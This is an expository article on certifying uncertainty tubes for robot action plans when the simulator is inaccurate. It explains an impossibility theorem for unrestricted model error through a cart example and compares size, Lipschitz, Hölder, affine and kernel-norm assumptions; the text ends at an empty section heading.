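# Certified uncertainty bounds when the model may be wrong: what is impossible and what smoothness assumptions make possible

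## What is certified, and from what information

A certified uncertainty bound for a moving system is a region, calculated before the system moves, that must contain every state the system could reach. Engineers use these bounds to decide whether a planned motion is safe. If they have exact equations for the system, they can calculate the region from those. The problem is harder when, as often happens in robotics, they have only a somewhat inaccurate simulator and a few measurements from the real system, and the motion is about to start.

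### A block of actions, about to run

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands. Many learned policies issue commands in blocks called action chunks. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), a study of policies that take in images and written instructions, distinguishes the prediction horizon (how many future actions the policy generates from one observation) from the execution horizon (how many of them the robot carries out before it looks again). During the execution horizon the robot runs open-loop, meaning that new observations do not change the commands. The longest open-loop stretches in leading systems last half a second to a second, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

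*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy of this kind that learned entirely in simulation. It predicts 16 actions and executes 8 before it computes again. The robot arm takes 15 commands a second, so it moves for a little over half a second without correction. The policy still succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 real pick-and-place trials, about twice the rate of a competing policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. But a person standing next to the arm needs to know what it will do in the next half second, and a success rate only describes the policy over many trials.

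Blocks may get shorter. Zeng and colleagues found that long open-loop stretches mainly help policies with a short memory imitate human demonstrators, and that policies with a long enough memory did best when they received a new observation after every action. Blocks are still common, and *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) chooses among several candidate blocks during execution because a committed block can be brittle when the hardware does not carry out its commands exactly.

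The simulator is another source of error. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list effects that simulators leave out or simplify: flexing joints, friction that changes with speed, the loss of motor torque as a battery drains, and wear on parts. Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate accurately because simulators use simplified approximations to keep the computation fast. A policy trained in such a simulator can depend on its errors, so a motion that looks excellent in simulation may be dangerous on the real robot.

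A person or program therefore has to check the block first. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a check for a real arm working next to people. Their software turns each block into a trajectory, computes the regions the arm and the person could each occupy, and allows the motion only if the two regions stay apart or any contact stays below an injury threshold. Otherwise the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. The check relies on an assumed limit on how far the arm strays from its intended trajectory. It is far from obvious how to obtain such a limit for a machine known only through a faulty simulator and a few trials.

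### The model error

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, give the problem a compact form. The *target system* is the real system on which the block will run. The *nominal model* is the known but imperfect model of it, such as a simulator. Write x(t) for the state at time step t, meaning the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that describes the system at that moment, and u(t) for the input applied then. The next state is

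x(t+1) = f₀(x(t), u(t)) + r(x(t), u(t)).

Here f₀ is the nominal model's prediction, and r is the *model error*, the target system's next state minus that prediction. Papers usually call r the residual. Because r is defined as this difference, the equation assumes little beyond the target system being deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state.

The model error is a function that can take a different value at every combination of state and input. Roboticists often summarise the gap between simulation and reality as a single average instead. Aljalbout and colleagues, for example, define it as the expected discrepancy over the states and actions that occur on the real system. Such an average helps in comparing two simulators, but it is little use for checking one particular motion, which may pass through the states where the simulator is least accurate.

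In principle, one can measure the model error at a single point by putting the machine in a known state, applying one input, recording where it ends up and subtracting the prediction. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar test for whole command sequences, replaying them in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. Huang and colleagues assume only isolated single steps, and use between 25 and 400 of them in their experiments with a simulated vehicle. They also assume a *noise bound*, a hard limit on the measurement error of each observation. This is an assumption about the sensor, because noise that follows a bell curve has no such limit, and larger errors only become less likely.

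### A cart and a wall

A very small case can carry the whole argument. A cart stands on a straight track at position x. According to the nominal model, a push of size u moves it to x + u. The real track is slightly uneven, so the cart ends up a bit off the predicted spot, by an amount that depends only on where the push begins:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + r(x(t)).

The plan is to give the cart four pushes of size 1, starting from x = 0. There is a wall at x = 4.9. Someone has tried the real cart once at each of three positions, with a noise bound of 0.05.

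| Push begins at | Measured model error | True model error lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 and 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.15 |

The nominal model puts the cart at 1, 2, 3 and finally 4.0, which leaves 0.9 to the wall.

### Tubes, sound and otherwise

The four pushes form a *plan*, a control sequence fixed in advance and executed without correction. The executed part of a robot's action block is also a plan. A *certifier* is a procedure that takes the nominal model, the measurements, the noise bound, the plan, and a description of the start and of the region to avoid. It either returns a tube or abstains.

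A *tube* is a sequence of sets, one per time step, meant to contain the target system's state. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes building one by advancing all possible runs together, rather than simulating each run to the end before starting another. At each step, the computer takes the set of states possible now and works out every state that could come next. This covers as much as an exhaustive simulation would, and the engineer then checks whether any of the sets overlap the forbidden region.

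For example, the cart's starting set is the single point 0, where the model error has been measured, so after one push the cart must be between 0.95 and 1.05. The second push starts somewhere in that interval, but the nearest measurement was made at exactly 1.

A tube is *sound* if it contains the trajectory that results from every model error the assumptions and data allow. This is much stronger than containing the trajectory of the one system being tested. A tube can do that by luck, and a certifier that relies on luck will eventually produce a tube that misses the true trajectory.

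Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all possible positions is sound but useless. Usefulness is usually measured by the *half-width*, which is half the largest distance between two points of a set, measured in the coordinates that matter for safety. The cart has only one coordinate. The simulated vehicle of Huang and colleagues has a state of six numbers, including its heading, speed and steering angle, but only the spread in position counts because the obstacles are regions on the ground.

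A *safety certificate* needs a sound tube that stays clear of the unsafe set at every time step. Some invented intervals for the cart's final position show how soundness, clearance and narrowness differ. An interval from 4.0 to 4.2 is narrow and well short of the wall, but if the data also allow a model error that carries the cart to 4.5, the interval is unsound and its distance from the wall does not show that the cart is safe. An interval from 3.5 to 5.5 might well be sound, but it overlaps the wall, so it cannot support a certificate. An interval from 3.0 to 4.8 is almost as wide, but it does support one if it is sound and the intervals for the earlier steps are sound and clear. A sound interval from 4.85 to 4.95 has a half-width of only 0.05, but it fails because it is not clear of the unsafe set. Narrowness still helps because room near an obstacle is limited. *Online Data-Driven Safety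 Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) therefore prefers tight sets among those that contain every reachable state, since a looser set makes the same safe plan harder to prove safe.

The simulated experiments of Huang and colleagues show both ways of going wrong. One common approach fits a single error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. This approach certified every plan for a simple point mass sent into a region without measurements. None of its tubes contained the real trajectory, and half of its certificates were *false certificates*, issued for plans that were unsafe on the target system. On the six-number vehicle, an older reachability method contained every trajectory it was tested on in the unmeasured region, but it certified none of the safe plans in the region with measurements.

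### What abstention means

To *abstain* is to return no certificate, which does not mean that the plan is unsafe. A certifier, as the term is used here, abstains both on plans it could show to be dangerous and on plans for which it has too little evidence. Some verification tools distinguish these cases. The verifier in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports a property as satisfied, violated or unknown, and the result is often "unknown" when the tube is loose.

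In one test, Huang and colleagues let a small neural network drive the simulated vehicle. The network issued blocks of 20 steps, or two seconds of driving, and the certifier checked each block without changing it. With 400 measurements spread over a fixed grid, it certified 69.5 per cent of the blocks that were in fact safe, and it issued no false certificates as long as its assumptions held. Whether rejecting about three safe blocks in ten is tolerable depends on what the robot does next. Stopping does little harm for an arm on a table but may be a poor choice for a vehicle in traffic.

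### A guarantee with no failure probability

"Deterministic" has two meanings here. First, the certifier uses no randomness, so the same inputs always give the same output. If two different target systems produce identical measurements, the certifier must therefore treat them identically, and the impossibility theorem relies on this fact. Second, the guarantee has no failure probability, so the tube always contains the trajectory if the assumptions hold.

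Much of the related work gives weaker, probabilistic guarantees. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) draws random starting states and disturbances, simulates them, and fits a set that is close to the true reachable set in a probabilistic sense. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) estimate three constants from samples. Each estimate is large enough with a probability the user chooses, and the safety guarantee holds with at least the cube of that probability. Choosing 95 per cent for each constant therefore gives a guarantee that holds with a probability of at least about 86 per cent. A deterministic guarantee has no such failure probability, but it still depends on its assumptions, and if one of them is false, the guarantee can fail without warning.

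One of the constants that Knuth and colleagues estimate is also the most useful assumption a deterministic certifier can make. A *Lipschitz bound* on the model error is a number L such that the model error changes by at most L times the distance between two points:

|r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ L · |z − z′|,

where z and z′ are any two combinations of state and input. If the height of a road has a Lipschitz bound of 0.1, two spots 3 metres apart differ in height by at most 0.3 metres. Any number larger than a valid bound is valid too, only less informative. The bound also belongs to a region. Knuth and colleagues illustrate theirs with a one-dimensional system whose model error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919 on the interval from −1 to 2, and they note that it can be larger outside.

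Nobody has supplied such a bound for the cart. Its final position is 4 plus the four model errors it meets on the way, so the plan is safe only if those errors add up to less than 0.9. An engineer who trusted the measurements, and assumed the last one held everywhere beyond x = 2, would add errors of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and expect the cart to stop at 4.3, 0.6 short of the wall. By the same estimate, the fourth push begins at 3.2, and a model error of 0.7 there would put the cart into the wall. That is seven times the largest measured error, but the measurements alone can't rule it out because none were taken beyond x = 2.

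## What measurements alone cannot support

The cart's three measurements also do not rule out a model error of 7, or even 700, at x = 3.2. Huang and colleagues base a theorem on this observation. It concerns *unrestricted* model error, which can take any value wherever nobody has measured it. If a plan passes through an unmeasured point, a deterministic certifier that allows for unrestricted error cannot return a tube that is both sound and finite.

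### Two tracks with the same measurements

The proof starts from any error function that fits the data. For the cart, take

r₀(x) = 0.1 · min(x, 1),

which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 1 and stays level after that. It passes exactly through the three measured values. On a track with this error, the four pushes take the cart from 0 to 1, 2.1, 3.2 and finally 4.3. (The theorem asks for a smooth function, and this one has a corner at x = 1. A smooth curve with the same value at 0 and the same values from 1 onwards gives the same positions.)

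The fourth push begins at 3.2. The nearest measurement is at 2 and the nearest start of another push is at 2.1, so the interval from 2.7 to 3.7 contains neither. Now put a bump in that interval. Let φ be a smooth function that equals 1 at 3.2 and 0 everywhere outside the interval, for example

φ(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − s²)) with s = (x − 3.2)/0.5, wherever |s| < 1.

Pick any height a above zero and define two new error functions:

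r₊(x) = r₀(x) + a · φ(x) and r₋(x) = r₀(x) − a · φ(x).

The real track could have the error r₊ or r₋. The bump is zero at 0, 1 and 2, so tests at those positions can give the same readings in both cases. A deterministic certifier then receives the same nominal model, readings, noise bound and plan, so it returns the same output. The first three pushes begin outside the bump, so the cart moves to 1, 2.1 and then 3.2 in both cases. The fourth push takes it to 4.3 + a in one case and 4.3 − a in the other.

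| Height a | Model error at 3.2 | Final position | Half-width needed to contain both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 or 0 | 4.4 or 4.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 or −0.5 | 4.9 or 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 or −2.9 | 7.3 or 1.3 | 3 |
| 100 | 100.1 or −99.9 | 104.3 or −95.7 | 100 |

At a = 0.6, one of the two carts reaches the wall, which is treated here as a place to avoid, not a physical barrier. Both tracks fit the data, so a sound tube must contain both final positions, and its half-width at that step must be at least a. Since a can be any positive number, no finite interval is wide enough.

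### The general statement

The cart's error depends only on its position. In general it depends on the state and the input together, so call each pair of state and input that the system passes through while it runs the plan a *query*. Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues assumes a finite set of measurements with a hard noise bound, a plan, and a smooth error function r₀ that fits the measurements. It also assumes that, when the plan runs on a system with the error r₀, one of the queries has a *data-free neighbourhood*: a small ball around it that contains no measured point and no other query of the same run. If that query comes at step τ, every sound tube satisfies

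half-width at step τ + 1 ≥ a · ‖P e_k‖ for every a > 0.

Here e_k is a unit step in the k-th state coordinate, and P converts a state into the coordinates that matter for safety. For the simulated vehicle, a sideways shift of one metre has length 1 after this conversion, and a change of heading has length 0. At least one coordinate gives a length above zero, so the right-hand side grows without limit as a grows. The certifier must therefore abstain or return a tube of infinite width.

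The proof uses the same argument as for the cart. It takes a smooth bump φ that is supported inside the data-free neighbourhood and equals 1 at the query, and defines two functions r± = r₀ ± a · φ · e_k. Both equal r₀ at every measured point, so any measurement noise that makes r₀ consistent with the data makes them consistent too. The runs on the two systems agree up to step τ because every earlier query lies outside the bump. At step τ the two next states differ by 2a in coordinate k, so any set that contains both has a half-width of at least a · ‖P e_k‖.

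By Corollary 2, no deterministic certifier for such a plan can simultaneously be sound, return a tube of finite width, and leave the error unrestricted beyond the measured points.

An engineer can easily give up soundness by accident, for example by assuming that the cart's error lies between −0.05 and 0.15 everywhere because it does at all three measured positions. Under that assumption the cart ends up between 3.8 and 4.5, at least 0.4 short of the wall, but a track with a bump of height 0.6 fits the same data and takes the cart to 4.9. More measurements can make this mistake worse. When Huang and colleagues fitted a single error bound to 25 measurements of their simulated vehicle, the tubes contained 42.2 per cent of the real trajectories in a region without measurements. With 400 measurements the figure fell to 4.5 per cent, because the extra measurements all came from a corridor elsewhere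 and narrowed the tubes without adding information about the region the vehicle was entering.

A certifier that abstains gives up the tube but keeps the other two properties. Soundness is a condition only on the tubes a certifier returns, so a certifier that returns none cannot violate it. A certifier can also abstain on only some plans. For example, it can abstain on the four-push plan but return the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 for a single push from x = 0. The error at x = 0 was measured, so that interval is sound even if the error is unrestricted everywhere else.

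### Testing the hypotheses

The data-free neighbourhood can be any size. The cart's third push begins at 2.1, only 0.1 from a measurement, and a bump narrower than 0.1 still fits between the two points. A finer grid of measurements therefore doesn't help if the query still falls between grid points.

The theorem would not apply if someone had measured the error without noise at exactly 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2, because each measurement would give the exact start of the next push and the tube would consist of single points. With a noise bound of 0.05, the second push can begin anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05. A finite list of measurements cannot cover every point of that interval, so measurements alone cannot support a bound for the cart's second push.

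The theorem also assumes a plan fixed in advance, but the two systems would diverge even without this assumption. A controller that watched the cart and adjusted each push would observe the same positions on both tracks up to the fourth push. It would therefore choose the same pushes, and the cart's final positions on the two tracks would still be 2a apart. The difference appears only after the fourth push, which is the last, so the controller has no chance to respond to it.

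The third assumption, which Huang and colleagues state in their supplement, is that the state can be any list of real numbers, but real machines have limits. If the cart's track had end stops at −2 and 10, the interval between them would be sound, with a finite half-width of 6. The plan would still get no certificate, because that interval contains the wall. A separate corollary covers this case. A sound certifier cannot certify a plan if even one error function allowed by the assumptions and the data leads the plan into the unsafe set. The track with a bump of height 0.6 is such a case, and it fits easily between the end stops.

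### Some restriction, but which?

It would be natural to conclude that a certifier has to assume the error is smooth. The theorem does not show this. Suppose the engineer knows from the construction of the track that the error never exceeds 0.25 in either direction, and knows nothing else about it. The error may even jump at every point. The first push still ends between 0.95 and 1.05 because of the measurement at 0. Each later push moves the cart by at least 0.75 and at most 1.25:

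| After push | Cart lies between | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.7 and 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.45 and 3.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 0.8 |

This tube is sound if the cap holds, and it stays 0.1 short of the wall, so the plan can be certified. Huang and colleagues say their theorem does not apply to certifiers that assume certain restrictions on the error, such as a cap on its size, a bound on its slope, or a formula with a few unknown parameters.

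The certificate depends on the cap, which the measurements cannot determine. With a cap of 0.3, the last interval would reach 4.95 and the certifier would have to abstain. The measurements at 1 and 2 also contribute nothing to the tube. Without a link between neighbouring points, each measurement determines the error only at its own position, so a hundred more like them would leave the last three intervals as wide as before.

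Knowing only that the error is smooth does not help either, because the bump φ has derivatives of every order and the engineer is left with the same two tracks. A numerical limit on the error's slope does help. A bump that rises from 0 to a over a distance of 0.5 must have a slope of at least 2a somewhere, so limiting the slope also limits the height. A smaller bump is still possible, so the uncertainty bound must keep some width.

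### Randomised certifiers

The proof relies on the certifier returning the same tube for both tracks. A randomised certifier might not, and Huang and colleagues limit their theorem to deterministic ones. They note, however, that a randomised certifier has the same probability of returning each output when its inputs are identical, and this is enough to work out what randomisation changes.

Suppose that, on every target system compatible with the data, with probability at least 1 − d the certifier either abstains or returns a tube containing the trajectory. Its tube then misses the r₊ trajectory with probability at most d, and the r₋ trajectory with probability at most d, so it misses at least one of them with probability at most 2d. With probability at least 1 − 2d, therefore, the certifier abstains or returns a tube that contains both, whose half-width is at least a at the last step. The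 data are the same for every a, and so are the output probabilities. Because a can be arbitrarily large, the certifier must abstain or return an infinite tube with probability at least 1 − 2d, which is 90 per cent when d is 5 per cent.

Using more than two tracks strengthens the bound. Choose bumps that send the cart to m different final positions, each more than 2w from the next, so that a tube of half-width w or less can contain at most one of them. Let p be the probability that the certifier returns such a narrow tube. On average it must succeed on at least m(1 − d) of the m tracks, where abstaining counts as success. But it succeeds on at most one track when the tube is narrow, and on at most m otherwise, so

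m(1 − d) ≤ p + (1 − p)m, which gives p ≤ d · m/(m − 1).

As m grows, the right-hand side falls to d, so a randomised certifier with a 5 per cent error allowance can return a finite tube at most 5 per cent of the time. It could reach that limit by returning an arbitrary finite tube 5 per cent of the time and abstaining otherwise, so randomisation gains nothing beyond the allowed errors.

The same inequality applies to a certifier that always returns a finite tube. For a large enough w, nearly all of its tubes have a half-width below w, so p is close to 1 and d must be too. On some target systems, its tube therefore almost never contains the trajectory.

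### The mean of an unknown distribution

Bahadur and Savage reached the same conclusion about averages in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). A confidence interval for a mean is a range calculated from a random sample, meant to contain the true mean with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. They asked whether such an interval can achieve that probability for every distribution the sample might come from.

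*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives three conditions under which bounded intervals cannot guarantee 95 per cent coverage of a mean. Every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of one of them, and any mixture of two of them is also in the set. If a procedure's intervals contain the true mean with at least 95 per cent probability under every such distribution, then under each one they also contain any other given number with at least that probability, which no bounded interval can do. If an interval is certain to have a finite lower end under even one of the distributions, its worst-case coverage is zero. The result also holds for randomised procedures and for those that decide during sampling when to stop.

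A rare extreme value plays the same role as the bump. Suppose a distribution with mean 0 is changed so that one draw in 10,000, on average, takes the value 10,000 · m, which makes the new mean m. A sample of 100 draws from the new distribution has a chance of 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 99 per cent, of containing no extreme value, and it then looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution. An interval that covers m 95 per cent of the time under the new distribution must therefore cover it at least 94 per cent of the time under the old one. This holds for any m, and making the extreme value rarer and larger brings the 94 per cent as close to 95 as desired.

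Assuming that the variance is finite does not rule out a rare extreme value, because a distribution with one can still have a finite variance. A known numerical limit on the values or their variance does help. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual intervals, which include a known upper limit on the values, a known variance parameter and a condition on how quickly large values become rare. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals that are valid at every sample size, even for distributions with no upper or lower limit, by restricting their moments (averages of powers of the values, such as the variance). According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), an upper bound on some moment must be known beforehand, and the intervals must widen without limit as a bound on the variance grows. Similarly,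 the sound tube grows with the cap on the cart's error.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) connects this result with many later ones, including one that closely resembles the cart example. To estimate the effect of a summer school, economists compare pupils who scored just below the admission cutoff with those just above it, and treat a jump in later performance as the effect of the school. But a smooth curve that is very steep at the cutoff can look just like a jump in any finite sample. The impossibility disappears if the economists assume a limit on how quickly performance can change with test scores on either side of the cutoff, much as a limit on the slope limits the size of the cart's bump. In Bertanha and Moreira's simulations, though, the usual test still made too many errors in finite samples even with slopes limited, so a method has to use the limit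 as well as assume it. Prediction methods that assume nothing about the distribution of their data face similar limits on what they can guarantee.

### A contraction with an unknown rate

The third theorem comes from numerical analysis. A *contraction* is a map T that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor: the distance from T(x) to T(y) is at most γ times the distance from x to y, for some γ below 1. The smallest such γ is the map's *modulus*. Applying T again and again leads to its fixed point x*, the one point that T leaves where it is. Anyone who knows the *gap*, 1 − γ, can calculate how far away the fixed point can still be:

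|x − x*| ≤ |x − T(x)| / (1 − γ).

If the last step was 0.01 long, a gap of 0.5 puts the fixed point within 0.02, but a gap of 0.001 only puts it within 10.

*Adaptivity, Anchoring, and the Exact Oracle Complexity of Stochastic Fixed-Point Iterations* (Shehu, 2026) shows that an algorithm cannot compute a guaranteed lower bound on the gap from noisy values of T at finitely many points unless it starts with a certified bound on the modulus. If the algorithm sometimes reports a positive lower bound when T halves every number, then for any chosen factor there is another contraction on which it overstates the gap by that factor with almost the same probability.

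Shehu also hides a steep bump in T. The algorithm makes a limited number of queries, so there is a small ball that all of them will miss with high probability. A bump inside that ball can raise the modulus from 0.5 to, say, 0.999. Unless a query lands in the ball, the algorithm receives the same values as before and reports the same upper limit on the modulus. If that limit was 0.5, the algorithm now overestimates one minus the modulus by a factor of 500. Comparing the values of T at two points cannot prevent this, because the distance between the values divided by the distance between the points never exceeds the modulus, and so gives only a lower bound on it.

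The argument needs a small repair for randomized algorithms. Shehu chooses a different hidden ball for each outcome of the coin tosses and then averages over the outcomes, but a single map has to work for all of them. Treating the tosses as part of the noise from the start fixes this, because one ball must then go unqueried with high probability over the tosses and the noise together. The abstract also claims more than the theorem proves when it rules out certificates for the distance to the fixed point. Such certificates can exist on a line, where two exact values with T(a) > a and T(b) < b show that the fixed point lies between a and b, whatever the modulus.

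A certified upper limit on the modulus restores the guarantee, even if the true modulus is much smaller, but a looser limit requires more queries. Knowing the form of T can also be enough. If T is known to have the form T(x) = γx + (1 − γ)z, it is equally steep everywhere, so it cannot be steeper at points the algorithm has not queried.

### The common construction

| Theorem | Data | Hidden change | What the data then fail to limit | A sufficient assumption |
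|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Model error at finitely many points | A bump between the points | The system's next state | A cap on the error's size or slope |
| Bahadur and Savage | Finitely many random draws | A rare extreme value | The mean | A known range or moment bound |
| Shehu | Noisy values of a map at finitely many points | A steep bump between the points | The factor by which the reported gap exceeds the true one | An upper limit on the modulus |

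All three proofs change the object being measured while keeping the data the same. The procedure calculates its answer from the data, so the same answer has to be right for both the original object and the altered one, yet the two can differ as much as the proof requires. For the cart, the two sets of data are identical. In the other two theorems, they coincide with a probability as close to 1 as desired, so those results concern how often a procedure is wrong.

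The proofs rely on different kinds of hidden bump, so different assumptions help. The cart's bump has to be tall, so limiting its height is enough to make the tube finite. The bump in Shehu's proof can be arbitrarily low as long as it is steep, so a height limit doesn't help certify the gap, which requires a limit on the slope.

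## Choosing how to restrict the model error

A restriction on the model error rules out some of the functions that fit the measurements. Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, call the remaining functions the feasible function set. If no function remains, the data contradict the restriction. The range of values that the remaining functions take at a given point is the *envelope*, the interval of model errors that the certifier must allow for there. The same three measurements of the cart give very different envelopes under different restrictions.

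### A cap on the size or a limit on the slope

The simplest restriction is a size cap, |r(z)| ≤ M, like the cap of 0.25 in the previous section. It gives every unmeasured point the same envelope, from −M to M, but doesn't limit the slope. Novara and colleagues point out that a wave of small height can be arbitrarily steep if its wavelength is short enough.

A Lipschitz bound links neighbouring points. If a measurement at zᵢ gave the reading r̃ᵢ with noise bound σ, then at any other point z

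r̃ᵢ − σ − L·|z − zᵢ| ≤ r(z) ≤ r̃ᵢ + σ + L·|z − zᵢ|.

Each measurement gives an interval of this kind, and the envelope is the overlap of these intervals. Suppose an engineer supplies L = 0.1 for the cart as a *declared bound*, which the certifier assumes is correct. On the example track of the previous section, the third push begins at 2.1 and the fourth at 3.2. The measurement at 2 limits the error to between 0.04 and 0.16 at 2.1, and to between −0.07 and 0.27 at 3.2. The other two measurements give wider intervals at both points.

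Unlike a cap, a Lipschitz bound lets new measurements narrow the envelope at points nobody has measured. One more reading of 0.1, taken at x = 3, would cut the half-width of the envelope at 3.2 from 0.17 to 0.07. Far from the data the cap of 0.25 is better, because the Lipschitz interval from a single measurement is wider than the cap's at distances above 2. An engineer who trusts both assumptions can intersect the two intervals, which gives an envelope from −0.07 to 0.25 at 3.2 without the extra reading.

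The hidden bumps in the impossibility proof show the same gain. Huang and colleagues calculate in their supplement how tall a bump can be in a gap of radius h between data points. A cap on the error's size allows the same height in every gap. A limit on the slope makes the maximum height proportional to h, so halving the gap halves it. With a limit on the second derivative, the maximum height is proportional to h² and falls to a quarter.

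### A constant for every pair of coordinates

For a machine with several coordinates, a single constant is crude. It has to cover the output that varies most and the direction in which it varies fastest, and it needs a distance that mixes metres with radians. Huang and colleagues instead use a table of constants, one for each output k of the model error and each state or input coordinate ℓ:

|r_k(z) − r_k(z′)| ≤ Σ_ℓ L_kℓ · |z_ℓ − z′_ℓ|.

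Their simulated vehicle has six state coordinates and two inputs, so its table has 48 entries. Only two need to be above zero, because the model error affects only the heading and depends only on the speed and the steering angle. A measurement is therefore just as informative a hundred metres away, provided the speed and steering angle are the same. In their simpler point-mass system, the error in velocity can change about 13 times as fast as the error in position, so a single constant for both would have to equal the larger rate.

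The cart example already uses a zero of this kind, because it assumes that the model's error depends on where a push begins and not on how hard the push is. But each zero is an assumption about the machine, so a measurement from one push applies to others only if that assumption is true.

### Rougher, smoother and straight-line errors

Some functions are continuous but too steep for any Lipschitz bound. The square root of x, for example, has an infinite slope at 0. A *Hölder condition* allows for them:

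|r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ C · |z − z′|^α, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 this is a Lipschitz bound. For smaller α, the envelope narrows as measurements get closer, but more slowly. At α = ½, a measurement has to be four times as close to halve the part of the width that comes from distance. Huang and colleagues cite a version developed for predictive control that has a separate condition for each coordinate.

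Bounding the second derivative by a number H goes the other way and limits how fast the slope can change. Between two exact measurements at a and b, the error then stays close to the straight line joining them:

|r(x) − line(x)| ≤ (H/2)·(x − a)·(b − x), which is at most H·(b − a)²/8.

For the cart, noise adds at most 0.05. With H = 0.2, the error halfway between 1 and 2 is within 0.075 of 0.1, compared with 0.1 under the Lipschitz bound. Outside the measured range, the Lipschitz bound is tighter, because small errors in the estimated slope grow with distance. With H alone, a single measurement gives no finite envelope anywhere else, since the slope could be anything. Certifiers can avoid this by limiting the slope as well.

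If the second derivative is zero everywhere, the error is *affine*. For the cart it is a straight line, r(x) = mx + b, and in general it is r(z) = Mz + b. Measurements at two positions are enough to bound the line. A system with d state and input coordinates needs at least d + 1 measurements that vary in every direction, which is nine for the simulated vehicle.

| Assumption about the cart's error | Envelope at 2.1 | Envelope at 3.2 |
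|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Size at most 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Changes by at most 0.1 × distance | 0.04 to 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| Changes by at most 0.1 × √distance | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.23 |
| Second derivative at most 0.2 in size | 0.03 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.53 |
| Straight line | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

The constants in the table are invented, so the table shows how each envelope changes with distance but does not rank the assumptions. The three readings are compatible with all the assumptions, including the assumption of a straight line, even though the example track levels off at x = 1 and is not straight.

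An affine error is the simplest case of a formula with unknown coefficients. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies systems built from known functions with unknown weights, such as a pendulum of unknown mass and length. It proves that random inputs are enough to learn the weights if the known functions are real-analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. It also gives counterexamples with functions that are infinitely differentiable, where random inputs may not be enough.

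A real-analytic function cannot be zero along a stretch of track and non-zero elsewhere, so requiring the model error to be real-analytic rules out the bump used in the cart example. The fixed list of functions is also needed, because the polynomial c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) is real-analytic and zero at all three measured positions, yet at 3.2 it equals about 8.4c, which can be any number if c is unrestricted.

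### Bounding the norm in a kernel space

Much of the work on learned models restricts the error in yet another way. A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely a function's values at two points are related. For the cart one could choose exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 centred at x′. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Each function in the space has a norm, a single number that measures its size and roughness together. For bumps with weights αᵢ centred at xᵢ,

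‖r‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 0.2 has a norm of 0.2. Building a feature much narrower than the bumps requires large weights of opposite sign, so its norm is large. The restriction is that r lies in the space and ‖r‖ ≤ Γ for a known number Γ.

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, show what this gives at an unmeasured point. With exact measurements,

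|r(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

Here s is the function of smallest norm that passes through the measurements. The factor P(x) depends only on the kernel and the measured positions. It is zero at each measured position, and for the bell-shaped kernel it approaches 1 far from all of them. Another exact measurement can narrow the resulting interval but never widen it.

If the cart's three readings were exact, s would have a norm of 0.13 and predict an error of 0.03 at 3.2. The envelope there would run from −0.10 to 0.15 with Γ = 0.2, and from −0.28 to 0.34 with Γ = 0.4, so its width depends heavily on Γ. The readings rule out any Γ below 0.13 but set no upper limit, because adding to s any multiple of a function in the space that is zero at all three positions gives another function that fits them, and its norm can be arbitrarily large.

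With this kernel, a norm bound is also a stronger assumption than a size cap and a Lipschitz bound combined. A norm bound of Γ implies a size cap of Γ and a Lipschitz bound of Γ, but the reverse does not hold. The example track has a Lipschitz bound of 0.1, but it is not in the kernel's space because it has a corner at x = 1, so no value of Γ is large enough.

For noisy measurements, Maddalena and colleagues enlarge the square root and add two terms, one for the effect of noise on the fitted curve and one for the regression's smoothing. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) gives a generally tighter deterministic bound without the smoothing term. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) covers functions with several outputs but still assumes a known norm bound. According to *On Uniform Error Bounds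 for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), deterministic kernel bounds tend to be too conservative. Knowledge of the noise distribution can narrow them, but the narrower bounds have some probability of failing.

### The case against norm bounds

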